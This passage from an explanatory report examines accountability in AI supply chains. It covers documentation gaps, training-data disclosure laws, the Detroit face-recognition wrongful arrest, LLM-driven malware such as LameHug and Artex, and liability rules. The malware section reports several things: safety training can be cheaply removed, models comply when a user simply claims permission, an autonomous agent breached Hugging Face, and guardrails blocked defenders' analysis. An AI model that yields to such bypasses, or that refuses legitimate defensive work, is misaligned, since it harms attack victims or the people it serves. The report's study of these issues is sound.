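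Model cards are similarly uneven. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) examined about 32,000 cards on Hugging Face. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and often left out limitations, evaluation and environmental impact. A completed training section may not help trace a fault, since it can list settings such as the learning rate without naming the training data.

Large companies have the staff to keep better records but do not always publish them. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led by Stanford researchers, scores major developers on 100 indicators of disclosure. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though the two averages are not strictly comparable because the researchers had revised the indicators and the selection of companies. Training data was among the least transparent areas in 2025. xAI and Midjourney each scored 14,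 but IBM scored 95, so a commercial developer can evidently disclose far more than most do.

Software can fill in some of the gaps in these records. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* studied 317,133 language models on Hugging Face and found that more than half of the licence and adaptation-method fields were empty. Its method, SemFin, uses a model's configuration file. Developers may neglect the model's description, but they can't easily leave out this file because the standard software needs it to load the parameters.

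SemFin uses the names of the settings in the file, without their values, and the tags on the model's page. The setting names change in regular ways when people adapt a model. Derived models often lose general settings, such as the one that controls randomness in the output, and gain specific ones for compression or a particular task. Classifiers trained on models with completed fields use these patterns to fill in missing fields. They identified the model type correctly in 97.7% of cases and the task in 91.3%.

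With the blanks filled in, the number of chains in which every adaptation method was known more than quadrupled, from 31,795 to 131,788. The paper describes this as an expansion of 75.9%, but that figure is the new chains' share of the final total. The share of licence patterns with a conflict rose only slightly, from 34.8% to 36.8%. The most common conflict was between a model licensed for non-commercial use and a descendant whose licence allowed commercial use.

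These guesses have limited value as evidence. SemFin infers how a developer adapted a known parent, so it would not have found the undisclosed base of Composer 2. Its classifiers also learn from labels that developers entered, some of which are probably wrong. Even a correct guess about a licence does not give anyone permission to use the model, because only the rights holder can grant that. The paper also proposes offering the guesses as suggestions to developers who are uploading a model, which is a better use for them.

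The fingerprint tests described in the previous section can separately check what developers declare. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool flags a model when its parameters strongly contradict the parent named on its page, but it does not treat a blank field as a contradiction.

### Compulsory summaries of training data

Two laws now require some developers to publish information about their training data. Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

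The template has sections for general information about the model, a list of data sources, and a description of how the provider processed the data. Providers must name large public datasets. For text and images collected from the web, they must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

Firm A's summary could therefore help Firm B discover that T and Hospital C's records share a source, but only if the summary lists the domain of the public website with the sample dialogues. It probably would not list a small medical site. The summary also does not identify which pages Firm A took, so Firm B could not use it to find or remove the duplicated dialogues.

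California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems offered to the public to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. The summary must cover twelve points, including:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
- the number and types of data points
- whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information
- whether the developer bought or licensed the data
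- when the developer collected it and first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data

The law also covers people who substantially modify a system, including by fine-tuning, so it would seem to apply to Firm B. But its definition of the public excludes a hospital's medical staff, so Firm B may not have to publish anything if only hospital doctors use the app. The law sets no penalty, so enforcement would depend on other laws, such as California's general ban on unlawful business practices.

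Days before AB 2013 took effect, xAI sued California, arguing that the law would force it to disclose trade secrets and compel it to speak. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

Neither law requires a list that an investigator could use to retrain a model without a suspect document, but both summaries help with the earlier step of deciding whom to ask for more information.

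### Objections and limited disclosure

xAI's objection has some force. A competitor who knew exactly which sources a developer had chosen, and in what proportions, could save much of the cost of finding out what works. Cesarano and Monperrus add that a developer may have licensed data under terms that forbid disclosure, and that a candid record may expose it to lawsuits. Openness can also bring criticism that secretive developers avoid, as it did for LAION. A rule that applies to everyone would at least remove this disadvantage.

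Small developers complain instead about the work. Somebody who fine-tunes a model over a weekend is unlikely to complete 36 fields. The SPDX group and the European Commission both allowed for this, with few compulsory fields and shorter lists of domains. Automation can also help. Rajbahadur and colleagues describe an industrial trial in which a company used SPDX records to generate parts of its model cards. A program can compute a hash or read a version number, but it cannot detect that a hospital's clerks record treatments the doctor dropped. Documentation may also benefit developers. *What's documented in AI?* reports that downloads rose moderately when its team added detailed cards to 42 popular models.

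Cesarano and Monperrus propose limited, signed disclosure to address the worries about secrecy and liability. A developer would attest to one property of a model without publishing everything behind it. For example, Firm B could ask whether T contains pages from the website that Hospital C copied. Firm A would sign a yes or no answer and reveal nothing else about T. If the answer were yes, Firm B would know to remove the duplicated dialogues from C.

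Firm A could still sign a false answer, either because it lied or because it searched its data badly. An independent auditor with access to T could sign instead, which would give Firm B more reason to trust the answer while keeping the data secret. Even an unaudited answer has some use, because if it turns out to be false, Firm B can prove who gave it and when. The industry would first have to agree on which properties firms attest to, in how much detail and to whom. Cesarano and Monperrus expect that regulators or customers will eventually have to require some of these disclosures.

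## A wrongful arrest and a chain of face-recognition suppliers

A written warning helps only if the people who receive it act on it. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches, after a face-recognition report that said in capital letters that it was not probable cause for an arrest. Williams had nothing to do with the theft. His lawsuit produced an unusually detailed record of how the error passed through several suppliers and two police forces.

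Much of that record comes from Williams's side. *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (King, 2023), prepared for Williams's lawyers, reconstructs the search. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and a university law clinic filed the *First Amended Complaint* (ACLU, 2023), which contains his allegations. Neither document was tested at trial, but both draw on sworn testimony or public statements by police officials.

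### One thief, 486 candidates

On 2 October 2018, a man in a baseball cap took five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. Cameras filmed him from above, and the cap shaded his face. Five months later, a detective sent stills from the video to the police department's Crime Intelligence Unit for a face-recognition search, and the unit forwarded them to the Michigan State Police.

The state police used a product from DataWorks Plus, a South Carolina company. The complaint describes it as a shell that can run other companies' matching algorithms. Michigan's version ran two algorithms, one made by Rank One Computing in about 2018 and one by NEC in about 2011. Each algorithm converts a face into a template, a mathematical description of its features, and compares it with the templates of photographs in a database. Closer templates get higher similarity scores. Michigan's database held about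 49 million photographs, including driving licence and arrest photos.

Some operators set a threshold score and see only the matches above it. Michigan's system instead appeared to return a fixed number of the highest-scoring photographs, however low their scores. The state police also sent the image to a separate FBI system.

| Search | Photographs returned | Williams's photographs |
|---|---|---|
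| Rank One | 243 | Expired licence photo in ninth place; newer one absent |
| NEC | 243 | Neither |
| FBI | 0 | Neither |

An analyst chose Williams's expired licence photo by eye, although Rank One's algorithm had scored eight others as more similar to the thief. She reported no detailed comparison for the other 485 photos. Her supervisor, who received only the two photos she had compared, approved the match four minutes later.

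The two algorithms searched the same database, so comparing their results gives a partial version of the counterfactual test used on the image-captioning program. With NEC's algorithm alone, there would still have been 243 candidates, but Williams would not have been among them. Rank One's algorithm was therefore a but-for cause of the lead against him. Replacing it would not necessarily have prevented a wrongful arrest, because the analyst might have picked another innocent person from NEC's candidates.

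### A face 43 pixels wide

King estimates that the thief's face measured about 43 by 44 pixels, with 17 to 20 pixels between the eyes. Vendors had told him they could process faces with 35 pixels between the eyes if everything else was nearly ideal. He knew of no large evaluation with faces this small.

Modern algorithms work on images of a certain size and enlarge smaller ones. King puts the likely size at 70 to 90 pixels a side, so the software would have had to enlarge the image from about 1,900 pixels to between 4,900 and 8,100. The extra pixels are estimated from neighbouring ones and add no information about the man's face. With less real detail, the scores of true and false matches move closer together.

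The people handling the image had several signs that a search using it might be unreliable. The analyst rated its quality as "poor" and marked eight of the 13 features on her comparison form as at least partly hidden. The FBI's search had returned nobody, and Williams's newer licence photo had not matched. King thinks these results should have prompted more scrutiny. DataWorks Plus had also told Detroit, when bidding for its own contract with the city, that images might be "unsearchable" without enough correction for angle and lighting.

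### Error rates across demographic groups

Williams is Black, and the thief appeared to be Black too. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that tests face-recognition algorithms, reported on demographic differences in December 2019. King quotes NIST's finding that the rate of false positives, or matches between photographs of two different people, often varies "by factors of 10 to beyond 100 times". According to the complaint, NIST found the highest rates among West African, East African and East Asian people and the lowest among Eastern Europeans. The two algorithms that Rank One submitted misidentified Black people far more often than white people. NEC submitted no algorithms to that part of the study.

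These differences make it plausible that bias contributed to the false match, but they cannot show that it did. If one group's false positive rate is ten times another's, nine in ten of that group's false matches would not have occurred at the lower rate, but the rates alone cannot establish whether a particular match is among them.

The rates are also hard to apply to Michigan's system. Suppose a system with a threshold wrongly matches one in a million pairs of different people. Searching 49 million photographs would produce about 49 false matches, and a rate ten times higher would produce about 490. A system that always returns 243 candidates would do so at either rate. Bias could still affect which faces reach the list and in what order. King's own research found that algorithms gave higher scores to pairs of different African American people than to comparable white pairs.

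NIST used good-quality photographs and no surveillance video, so its figures may not hold for a shaded face 43 pixels wide. A direct test would be to repeat the search with the same version of Rank One's algorithm, changing one condition at a time. King had neither the algorithm nor the similarity scores, so although he could name several conditions that make false matches more likely, he could not say how much each contributed to this match.

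### The line-up and the warrant

The state police report called the match an investigative lead only and said officers needed further evidence before an arrest. Donald Bussa, the detective who took over the case in May 2019, tried to arrange for people who had been in the store to view a photo line-up. One salesperson had spoken to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds. Shinola did not want to make its employees appear in court, and none took part in a line-up.

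Bussa asked a loss-prevention contractor, who had seen only the surveillance video, to identify the suspect from a line-up of six photographs. The ACLU alleges that another detective told the contractor about the face-recognition match beforehand, that Bussa stood nearby, and that she compared the photographs with a still she had brought. She picked Williams. The line-up used his newer licence photo, which neither algorithm had returned.

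Her choice added little to the evidence. A random guess would have picked Williams one time in six, and she was more likely than that to pick him because software had already selected him for resembling the man in the video. In the line-up, she mostly repeated the comparison the software had made.

Bussa wrote in his warrant request that face recognition "came back with a hit". He did not mention that the contractor had never seen the thief, or that the match was to an expired photo. According to the complaint, a supervisor with no investigative experience approved the request, and neither the prosecutor nor the magistrate received the video. Bussa also had a licence plate number from thefts he thought the same man had committed, but nothing connected it to Williams. Nobody asked where Williams had been at the time of the theft. He says he was driving home from work outside Detroit.

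Police arrested him in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors dropped the charge two weeks later.

### The settlement

Williams sued the city, its police chief and Bussa, but not the Michigan State Police, DataWorks Plus, Rank One or NEC. Most of his claims concerned unlawful arrest, and he could argue that police lacked grounds to arrest him without proving why the algorithm had matched him.

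Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000, according to *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (White, 2024). The agreement, attached to the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024), states that it is not an admission of liability. But in 2020, the city's top lawyer had told a public meeting that "we would be conceding liability".

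The rules in the settlement closely follow what went wrong:

| In Williams's case | Rule under the settlement |
|---|---|
| Police searched with a poor image | Examiners must reject unsuitable images and list any flaws in their report |
| The warrant request did not say that the matched photo was old | The report must give the dates of all the person's photos in the database and accompany any warrant request |
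| The line-up followed from the match alone | Police need independent evidence against a suspect before holding a photo line-up |
| The contractor had seen only the video, and Bussa was present | Only eyewitnesses may take part, and the officer in charge must not know who the suspect is |
| A match and a line-up led to a warrant | Police need further reliable evidence and written approval from two commanding officers |

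Detroit also agreed to audit arrests and warrants that followed face-recognition leads, using search records from February 2017 onwards, and to tell prosecutors about any that lacked independent evidence. The court can enforce the agreement for four years.

Some safeguards existed before the arrest but did not protect Williams. The police department told Michigan Public (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024) that only general policies applied when officers arrested him, and that a specific one came later. According to the complaint, however, the specific policy dates from September 2019, almost four months before the arrest. It limited face-recognition searches to violent crimes and home invasions, so it would have ruled out a search over stolen watches. But it did not require police to review old searches, and the warrant remained active.

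The settlement places no duties on the suppliers. Its new report form includes a ticked box for DataWorks Plus, so the company evidently kept its customer. The Daily Herald reported that DataWorks Plus did not respond to requests for comment when the case became public. Rank One defended the accuracy of its technology and distanced itself from how police had used it.

Detroit police now rarely use face recognition. BridgeDetroit reports that they ran nine searches in one recent year and obtained a single lead. That suggests stricter screening, but nine searches are too few to show much about how reliable the leads are.

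### Why every link has a disclaimer

In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2023), Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers about the questions in responsible-AI guidelines. The engineers tended to see ethical responsibilities as someone else's, and Widder and Nafus partly blame modularity for this. Someone who builds a general-purpose module may not know how customers will use it, and someone who assembles modules may not know how they work inside. Each can reasonably leave some ethical questions to the next or previous person in the chain.

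The Williams case has a similar pattern, though the study did not cover it. Rank One could not control which images police submitted, and Bussa had no training in how the algorithm worked. People who receive a disclaimer may lack the time, knowledge or authority to take the care it calls for. The ACLU of Maryland wrote in a letter to the Maryland State Police that police had received such warnings before most of the known wrongful arrests involving face recognition.

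In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on a human operator who had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's analogy, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

Detroit's police chief at the time, James Craig, blamed the last investigator, Bussa, calling the case "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". Bussa had not chosen the image, the algorithm or the candidate. The complaint lends some support to Elish's idea, alleging that Bussa had received no training as a detective and that colleagues did not correct practices they thought might be inappropriate.

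But Bussa had much more control than the idea of a moral crumple zone assumes. He could have checked Williams's whereabouts, waited for a real eyewitness or told the magistrate about the weaknesses in the evidence. Craig didn't protect the technology's reputation either. He said it would misidentify people about 96% of the time if used alone, though this appears to have been an estimate rather than a test result. The city paid the settlement, and the prosecutor apologised for her office's part, as PBS's *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws* reports. The moral crumple zone therefore describes some of the public criticism better than it describes who had control or who paid.

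It fits a case from Baltimore County, Maryland, even less well. In October 2025, Omnilert's gun-detection system flagged a student's crisp packet as a possible weapon outside a high school. The school district's security staff reviewed and cancelled the alert. The principal, who had not seen the cancellation, contacted the school's police officer, who called for support. Armed officers handcuffed and searched the student and found no gun. Omnilert said that the process had worked as intended, because the system is designed to flag possible threats for people to check. King makes a similar point about the Detroit search, which "did what it was configured to do". In both cases, the suppliers' products depended on human review, and the harm occurred when that review, or what followed it, failed.

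### What an injured person can do

Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, distinguish four responses to harm from an AI supply chain. Recourse stops the harm, repair corrects it, reparation compensates for it, and prevention keeps it from happening. Each must be achievable, and the parties who can provide it must agree or face enough pressure to comply.

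Williams obtained recourse when prosecutors dropped the charge, and reparation when the city paid him. The new police rules are a form of prevention. Repair was harder because no payment could undo the arrest, which his daughters had watched. Williams had also asked the court to stop Detroit from searching any database that contained his photographs. The settlement instead restricts how police use a match, but still lets them request searches of the state's database.

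Hopkins and colleagues argue that market structure affects which responses are realistic. In their hypothetical example, a company updates a speech-to-text model, which then mistranscribes certain medical terms spoken by doctors with particular accents. The errors enter patients' records. Another company's model uses those records to estimate the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and begins to miss patients in danger.

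If one firm supplies the whole system, it can find and fix the fault internally. But hospitals can't see inside the system or easily replace one part, and the firm has little incentive to admit responsibility. If one firm makes all the models but an independent company runs the patient-records platform, that company may notice the change and press for a repair. A hospital might still have to give up the whole bundle to get rid of the faulty model.

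In a competitive market, the hospital can switch to another sepsis model and has more power to demand refunds. However, the new model may depend on the same faulty transcripts, and separate firms may not know enough about one another to find the cause. This analysis is conceptual and uses no data from real disputes, so it suggests where obstacles might arise but not how common they are.

Michigan's system was closest to the competitive case, because DataWorks Plus could run algorithms from different companies. A dissatisfied police force could replace Rank One's algorithm or demand better terms. Williams had no such power because, like the patient in the example, he had no contract with any supplier and had not chosen to use the system. He could not find out what similarity score the algorithm had given his face, because the state police had left it out of their report and his expert never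 received it.

Few people harmed by false face matches seem to have sued the suppliers. The ACLU of Maryland lists six lawsuits over wrongful arrests and false face matches. Only one has a company in its title, the eyewear group EssilorLuxottica, which does not supply face recognition. Case titles can omit defendants, so the list may hide some suits against suppliers. But suing the police has a practical advantage for someone in Williams's position, because evidence that officers skipped basic checks is much easier to obtain than evidence of why an algorithm ranked one face ninth among 49 million photographs.

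## Malware that used an open-weight model through a public host

Unlike Robert Williams, who could sue the police force that arrested him, people whose files a foreign state's hackers have stolen rarely have anyone they can realistically sue, even when investigators know which AI model the hackers used. LameHug, malware from July 2025, is one example. Attackers emailed it to Ukrainian government bodies, disguised as a ministry document. It collected basic information about the infected computer and copied documents from it by sending descriptions of these tasks to a language model, which turned them into commands.

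CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, announced the discovery of the LAMEHUG malware on 17 July 2025 in *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software*. The malware used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands*. It sent its requests to Hugging Face rather than containing the model itself. Hugging Face hosts models for download and also offers access to them through its own service.

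Analysts identified the model without the statistical tests that investigators need when a base model is undisclosed. They had the malware itself, in two variants according to Security Affairs' *LameHug*, and a program that calls a hosting service normally has to specify which model to use.

Identifying the attackers was harder. SSSCIP's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), the Ukrainian government's account in English, links the attack with "moderate confidence" to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russian special services. Mishcon de Reya's *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025) points out that CERT-UA gave no reasons for the link. MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques, repeats the attribution without that qualification, but it cites three references and may rest on further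 evidence.

The official response was mainly to warn possible targets. The English account names neither the model nor the host, and it mentions no action by Alibaba or Hugging Face. Alibaba could not have recalled the model, because anyone could already have downloaded it.

Knowing which model the malware used also does little to establish causation. Programs that search a computer and copy its documents existed long before language models, and the attackers could have written the commands into the malware themselves. Qwen was therefore probably not a but-for cause of the thefts, although newly generated commands may have made the malware harder to recognise.

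### What each party could have known and prevented

The attackers knew what they were doing and could have prevented all of the harm by not attacking, without burdening anyone else. But accountability in Bovens's sense requires a forum that can question and punish them, and Ukrainian courts are unlikely to get a Russian intelligence service to appear before them.

Hugging Face was probably the only other party that could have noticed the misuse as it happened. But a request for a command that lists the documents in a folder looks the same whether it comes from a spy or from a technician making backups. Suppose a host receives 10 million requests a day, 100 of them from malware, and its filter catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 90 malicious requests and about 10,000 lawful ones. Monitoring each account's requests over time would work better, but the host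 would have to keep more of its customers' data.

Strict filters can also hurt defenders. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the company first asked leading commercial models to help analyse the attack, but their safety guardrails blocked the work. It then turned to GLM, a Chinese open-weight model.

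Alibaba could foresee that some people would misuse a coding model, but it had no way to monitor what they did with downloaded copies. It could have trained the model to refuse suspicious requests, but *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research that cheaply removed such training and left the model's abilities largely intact. Refusals can fail even when the training is left in place. Cisco Talos, a security research group that studied how attackers use AI, found that models often complied after a user simply claimed to have permission. Removing the knowledge of system commands from Qwen would have been more thorough, but it would have ruined the model for programmers. Keeping the parameters private would have taken the model away from everyone who needs to run it on their own computers.

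LameHug used Alibaba's own version of Qwen, so no separate fine-tuner was involved, but other cases do involve one. Cisco Talos describes an attacker who gave up on a censored model and switched to an uncensored version, which completed the task. Someone who deliberately removes a model's refusals knows what the change makes possible and can decide not to publish the result. Withholding it would also keep it from security researchers, who have lawful uses for such models. A fine-tuner can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Williams and colleagues cite a study in which training on harmless, commonly used data did so.

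### Similar cases in 2026

Closedquorum is the closest match in structure. This malware queries several commercial models for its next step and follows the most common answer. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google's Gemini, and reports that the malware can keep running if it loses access to one of them. As with LameHug, analysts could identify the models from the program. But if any one of the four services is enough to keep the malware running, none of them is a but-for cause, and a provider that blocks it achieves little unless the others block it too.

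Neely (2026), in *When command and control moves into model APIs*, notes that Cisco Talos has not confirmed any real attack with Closedquorum. The public copy contains only dummy credentials. Neely thinks attackers expose themselves by relying on commercial services, because their requests may leave traces and providers can refuse the requests or close accounts. But nobody has shown that any provider would recognise the requests.

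Attackers have done damage with Artex, an open-source program that coordinates AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Security testers also do this kind of work lawfully. *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* (Vehent, 2026) reports that seven South Korean financial institutions disclosed breaches between late September and early October 2026. The security company CrowdStrike identified Artex from files on the attackers' servers.

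Artex works with almost any language model. The FBI found that attackers mostly chose DeepSeek's Flash models (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*). These models were cheap and capable, and had no noticeable guardrails when the user described the work as security testing.

| | LameHug | Closedquorum | Artex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-Coder | Up to four | Any, most often DeepSeek's |
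| Where the model runs | Hugging Face's service | Several commercial services | Commercial services or the attackers' servers |
| Confirmed victims | Ukrainian government bodies | None | Banks, government agencies and others |
| If one host blocks it | Stops until the attackers switch | Continues with the others | Depends on where the model runs |

Vehent argues that closing accounts no longer works once attackers run open-weight models on their own machines. But hosts still matter in some Artex attacks, because Amazon found groups that used commercial models through stolen access keys. The models' providers could cancel those keys, and the keys' owners could notice the charges.

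Artex's developer said the attacks ran "entirely counter to my original intent" (Cox, 2026, *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*). The developer denied responsibility, removed the code and announced that future versions would be closed, but other people kept distributing copies. ThreatBook, the supplier of a similar tool called CyberStrikeAI, discontinued it after attackers used it, but independent versions stayed online (The Hacker News, 2026, *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI*). Stable Diffusion 1.5 had also stayed in circulation after its withdrawal.

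By 20 October 2026, the US government had banned its agencies from using DeepSeek's models. Chan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban* that the reasons include the company's servers in China and possible Chinese access to sensitive data. The ban does not stop an attacker from downloading a model.

### Duties on developers, modifiers and hosts

The argument for regulating base-model developers starts from their position at the top of the chain, where they have the most money and expertise and can build in safeguards that reach every customer. Ramakrishnan (2026), in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, adds that society relies heavily on these developers to find and reduce the risks of their own models. Ramakrishnan considers liability after the event inadequate by itself and in some respects perverse, and wants government bodies or neutral experts to check developers'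 precautions beforehand.

Williams and colleagues say such duties could include vetting customers, watching for fine-tuning on dangerous material, cancelling access, and testing how much more dangerous a model becomes when somebody modifies it. A developer can do all of this if it keeps the model on its own servers. Only the testing is of much use for an open-weight model like Qwen, because the developer doesn't control access to the model. A developer worried about penalties might forbid harmless modifications or store customers' conversations for long periods.

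The case for regulating downstream developers is that they can undo whatever the law requires upstream developers to do, and can make a model more capable at little expense. In one study that Williams and colleagues cite, most of the techniques for improving a finished model helped more than using five times the training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

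Williams and colleagues are nevertheless cautious about regulating downstream developers. There are thousands of them, from hobbyists to multinationals, and compliance costs burden the small ones most. Some modify a model that they can reach only through another company's servers, so they may be unable to assess or fix the risks they create. Regulators would also have many more developers to supervise. Finally, verified cases of harm from modified models are "surprisingly scarce", though this may be because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm.

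They therefore recommend voluntary guidance first, then duties on base-model developers that cover foreseeable modifications. If these prove insufficient, a downstream developer would have duties only after modifying a regulated model, and only in either of two situations:

- The developer knowingly altered the model's safeguards in a significant way.
- The developer had other reasons to believe that the change could create an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the base model's maker.

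Such a developer would have to register, then show either that the modification had not raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that new safeguards addressed the added risk. The European Union has set its own threshold for when a developer who modifies a model takes on duties.

This test would not have affected LameHug. The attackers used Qwen with its original safeguards, and a hacking group that works for an intelligence service would not have registered anyway. The proposal makes more sense for uncensored models that other people publish and attackers then use. It does not cover hosts, which Williams and colleagues list as a subject for further work.

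Other proposals divide the duties along the whole chain. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (2024), from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with members from industry and civil society, suggests safeguards for several parties, including hosts and people who adapt models. Under this approach, Alibaba would test and document Qwen, Hugging Face would enforce its usage rules, and a fine-tuner would document any changes.

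The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, found support for a similar division in the public comments for its *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024). Some commenters favoured making developers accountable, because they know most about a model and make the critical early decisions. The argument for also holding deployers accountable was that many risks depend on how people use a model and cannot all be found beforehand. Many commenters wanted accountability to cover a system's whole life, with each party answering for its own role.

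Shared duties match what each party can see and control, but they also make it easier for each party to assume that another will act, as the engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed tended to do. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), which covers seven stages of the chain up to end users, advises policymakers to decide first which harm they want to address. A duty on the host is the natural choice if they want to stop a campaign that runs through a public service. If they are worried about what any downloaded copy can do, only a duty that applies before release can help.

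### How much suppliers should pay

Another option is to make suppliers pay for some of the damage. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that liability is particularly useful when AI harms third parties. Dissatisfied customers can put pressure on a supplier by moving to a competitor, but the Ukrainian officials were not Alibaba's customers and could not do this.

However, liability does not always make suppliers more careful. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that is liable for accidents in its customers' products. In one case, the provider raises its fees to cover the expected cost, and nobody's investment in safety changes. The analysis is about accidents rather than deliberate misuse, and a company that gives an AI model away has no fee to raise.

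The economist Joshua Gans models deliberate misuse of AI in work summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (2026). In his model, providers sell one service at one price to productive users, attackers and defenders. If the price rises, attackers and defenders both put in less effort, and the attackers' chance of success stays the same. If victims receive compensation, they defend themselves less and attackers profit more.

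A simple textbook contest, not taken from Gans's paper, shows how both effects can arise. Let *V* be the value of a successful attack to the attacker and *L* the defender's loss. The attacker buys an amount *a* of the AI service and the defender buys *d*, both at price *p*, and the attack succeeds with probability *a*/(*a* + *d*). Each side buys more until another unit is no longer worth its price, which gives

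*V d*/(*a* + *d*)² = *p*  and  *L a*/(*a* + *d*)² = *p*

Dividing the first equation by the second gives *a*/*d* = *V*/*L*, so the probability of success is *V*/(*V* + *L*), which does not depend on the price. With *V* = 50 and *L* = 150, the attack succeeds 25% of the time. If the provider must compensate the defender for half of the loss, the defender has only 75 at stake and buys less protection, so the probability rises to 50/125, or 40%. The attacker's expected profit, *V*³/(*V* + *L*)², rises from about 3 to 8.

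Gans concludes that liability can improve total welfare while increasing harm, because attackers and defenders waste fewer resources fighting each other. The best level of liability depends on how many productive users the resulting price increase would drive away. With a single provider, and with attackers' and defenders' access held fixed, partial liability can be best, but full liability is never best for a service worth providing.

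The model also covers guardrails that leave productive uses intact. When competition is strong, society does best if every provider has them, but a provider can gain by dropping its own if liability is too low. A rule requiring all providers to use guardrails would make liability redundant.

These results apply only partly to LameHug and Artex. A higher price does not deter attackers who use stolen keys, and attackers who run a free model themselves pay only for computing power. The guardrails that blocked Hugging Face's investigation were also less selective than those in the model.

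### Disagreements of fact and of value

Better evidence could settle one part of this debate, which is whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. CEPA, a Washington policy institute that opposes restrictions, cites the cybersecurity expert Anne Neuberger, who expects AI to benefit defenders more in the end. The security engineer Eric Rescorla, writing as ekr (2026), thinks the current situation favours attackers and may do so for some time. They could both be right, since Neuberger is describing the long run and Rescorla the present and near future.

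CEPA also argues that restrictions will at best delay determined hackers. But a delay can be valuable if defenders use it. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank that gets a new AI model before attackers do and uses the time to repair its software. A long enough head start can make full liability the best policy, but everyone else then has to wait for the model. If the wait does too much harm, a shorter head start with partial liability may be better. Experiments could help to show how much time defenders would need in practice.

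We cannot decide from evidence alone whether a government should accept a policy that raises total welfare but also leads to more successful attacks. Someone who weighs all gains and losses equally could accept it, while someone who gives priority to victims who never chose to deal with the supplier might not. We also cannot decide from evidence alone how much privacy customers should give up so that hosts can detect a few criminals, or who should bear a loss when the attacker cannot be made to pay.

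A limited duty on hosts avoids many of these disputes. Before CERT-UA's alert, Hugging Face would have had to distinguish LameHug's requests from ordinary ones. Afterwards, it could search requests for the malware's fixed task descriptions and close the accounts that had sent them. The attackers could have moved to another host, but the closures would have affected very few lawful users.

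## The European Union's rules for chains of model makers

Two European Union (EU) laws assign accountability along an AI supply chain even when nobody can tell which component caused a failure. The AI Act gives each party duties that depend on its role and apply before any harm occurs. The new Product Liability Directive sets out who must compensate an injured person. That person can claim from the maker of the finished product without identifying which dataset or model was at fault.

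### Roles under the AI Act

The AI Act treats models separately from AI systems, which are the products and services that firms build on models. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with recent changes marked, gives the Act's definitions. A provider develops a system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. A deployer uses a system for professional purposes. In the medical-notes example, Firm A is the provider of the language model, Firm B is the provider of the app, and a clinic that uses the app is a deployer.

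The European Commission, the EU's executive, considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, images or video. The Commission's *Article 53* page lists the duties of such a model's provider. The provider must give firms that build on the model enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act. It must also give regulators details of the training and testing on request, have a copyright policy, and publish the summary of training content described earlier.

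Firm B would therefore learn about the model's known weaknesses, but the Act lets Firm A protect its trade secrets. The documentation duties do not apply to open-source models with public parameters, unless a model is capable enough to pose "systemic risks". A firm that builds on an open model may receive less documentation than a paying customer of a closed one, but it can examine the parameters itself.

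For high-risk systems, such as many medical devices, a provider's duties can pass to someone else. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a deployer, distributor or other third party becomes the provider if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies such a system, and the result is still high-risk
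- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

If a clinic sets up a general-purpose chatbot to screen X-rays, the clinic becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the chatbot's maker is no longer the provider of that system. The maker must still help the clinic. Amendments in 2026 spelled out that this includes handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. But the maker owes none of this if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. One sentence in the terms of use might be enough, so makers have a reason to include it.

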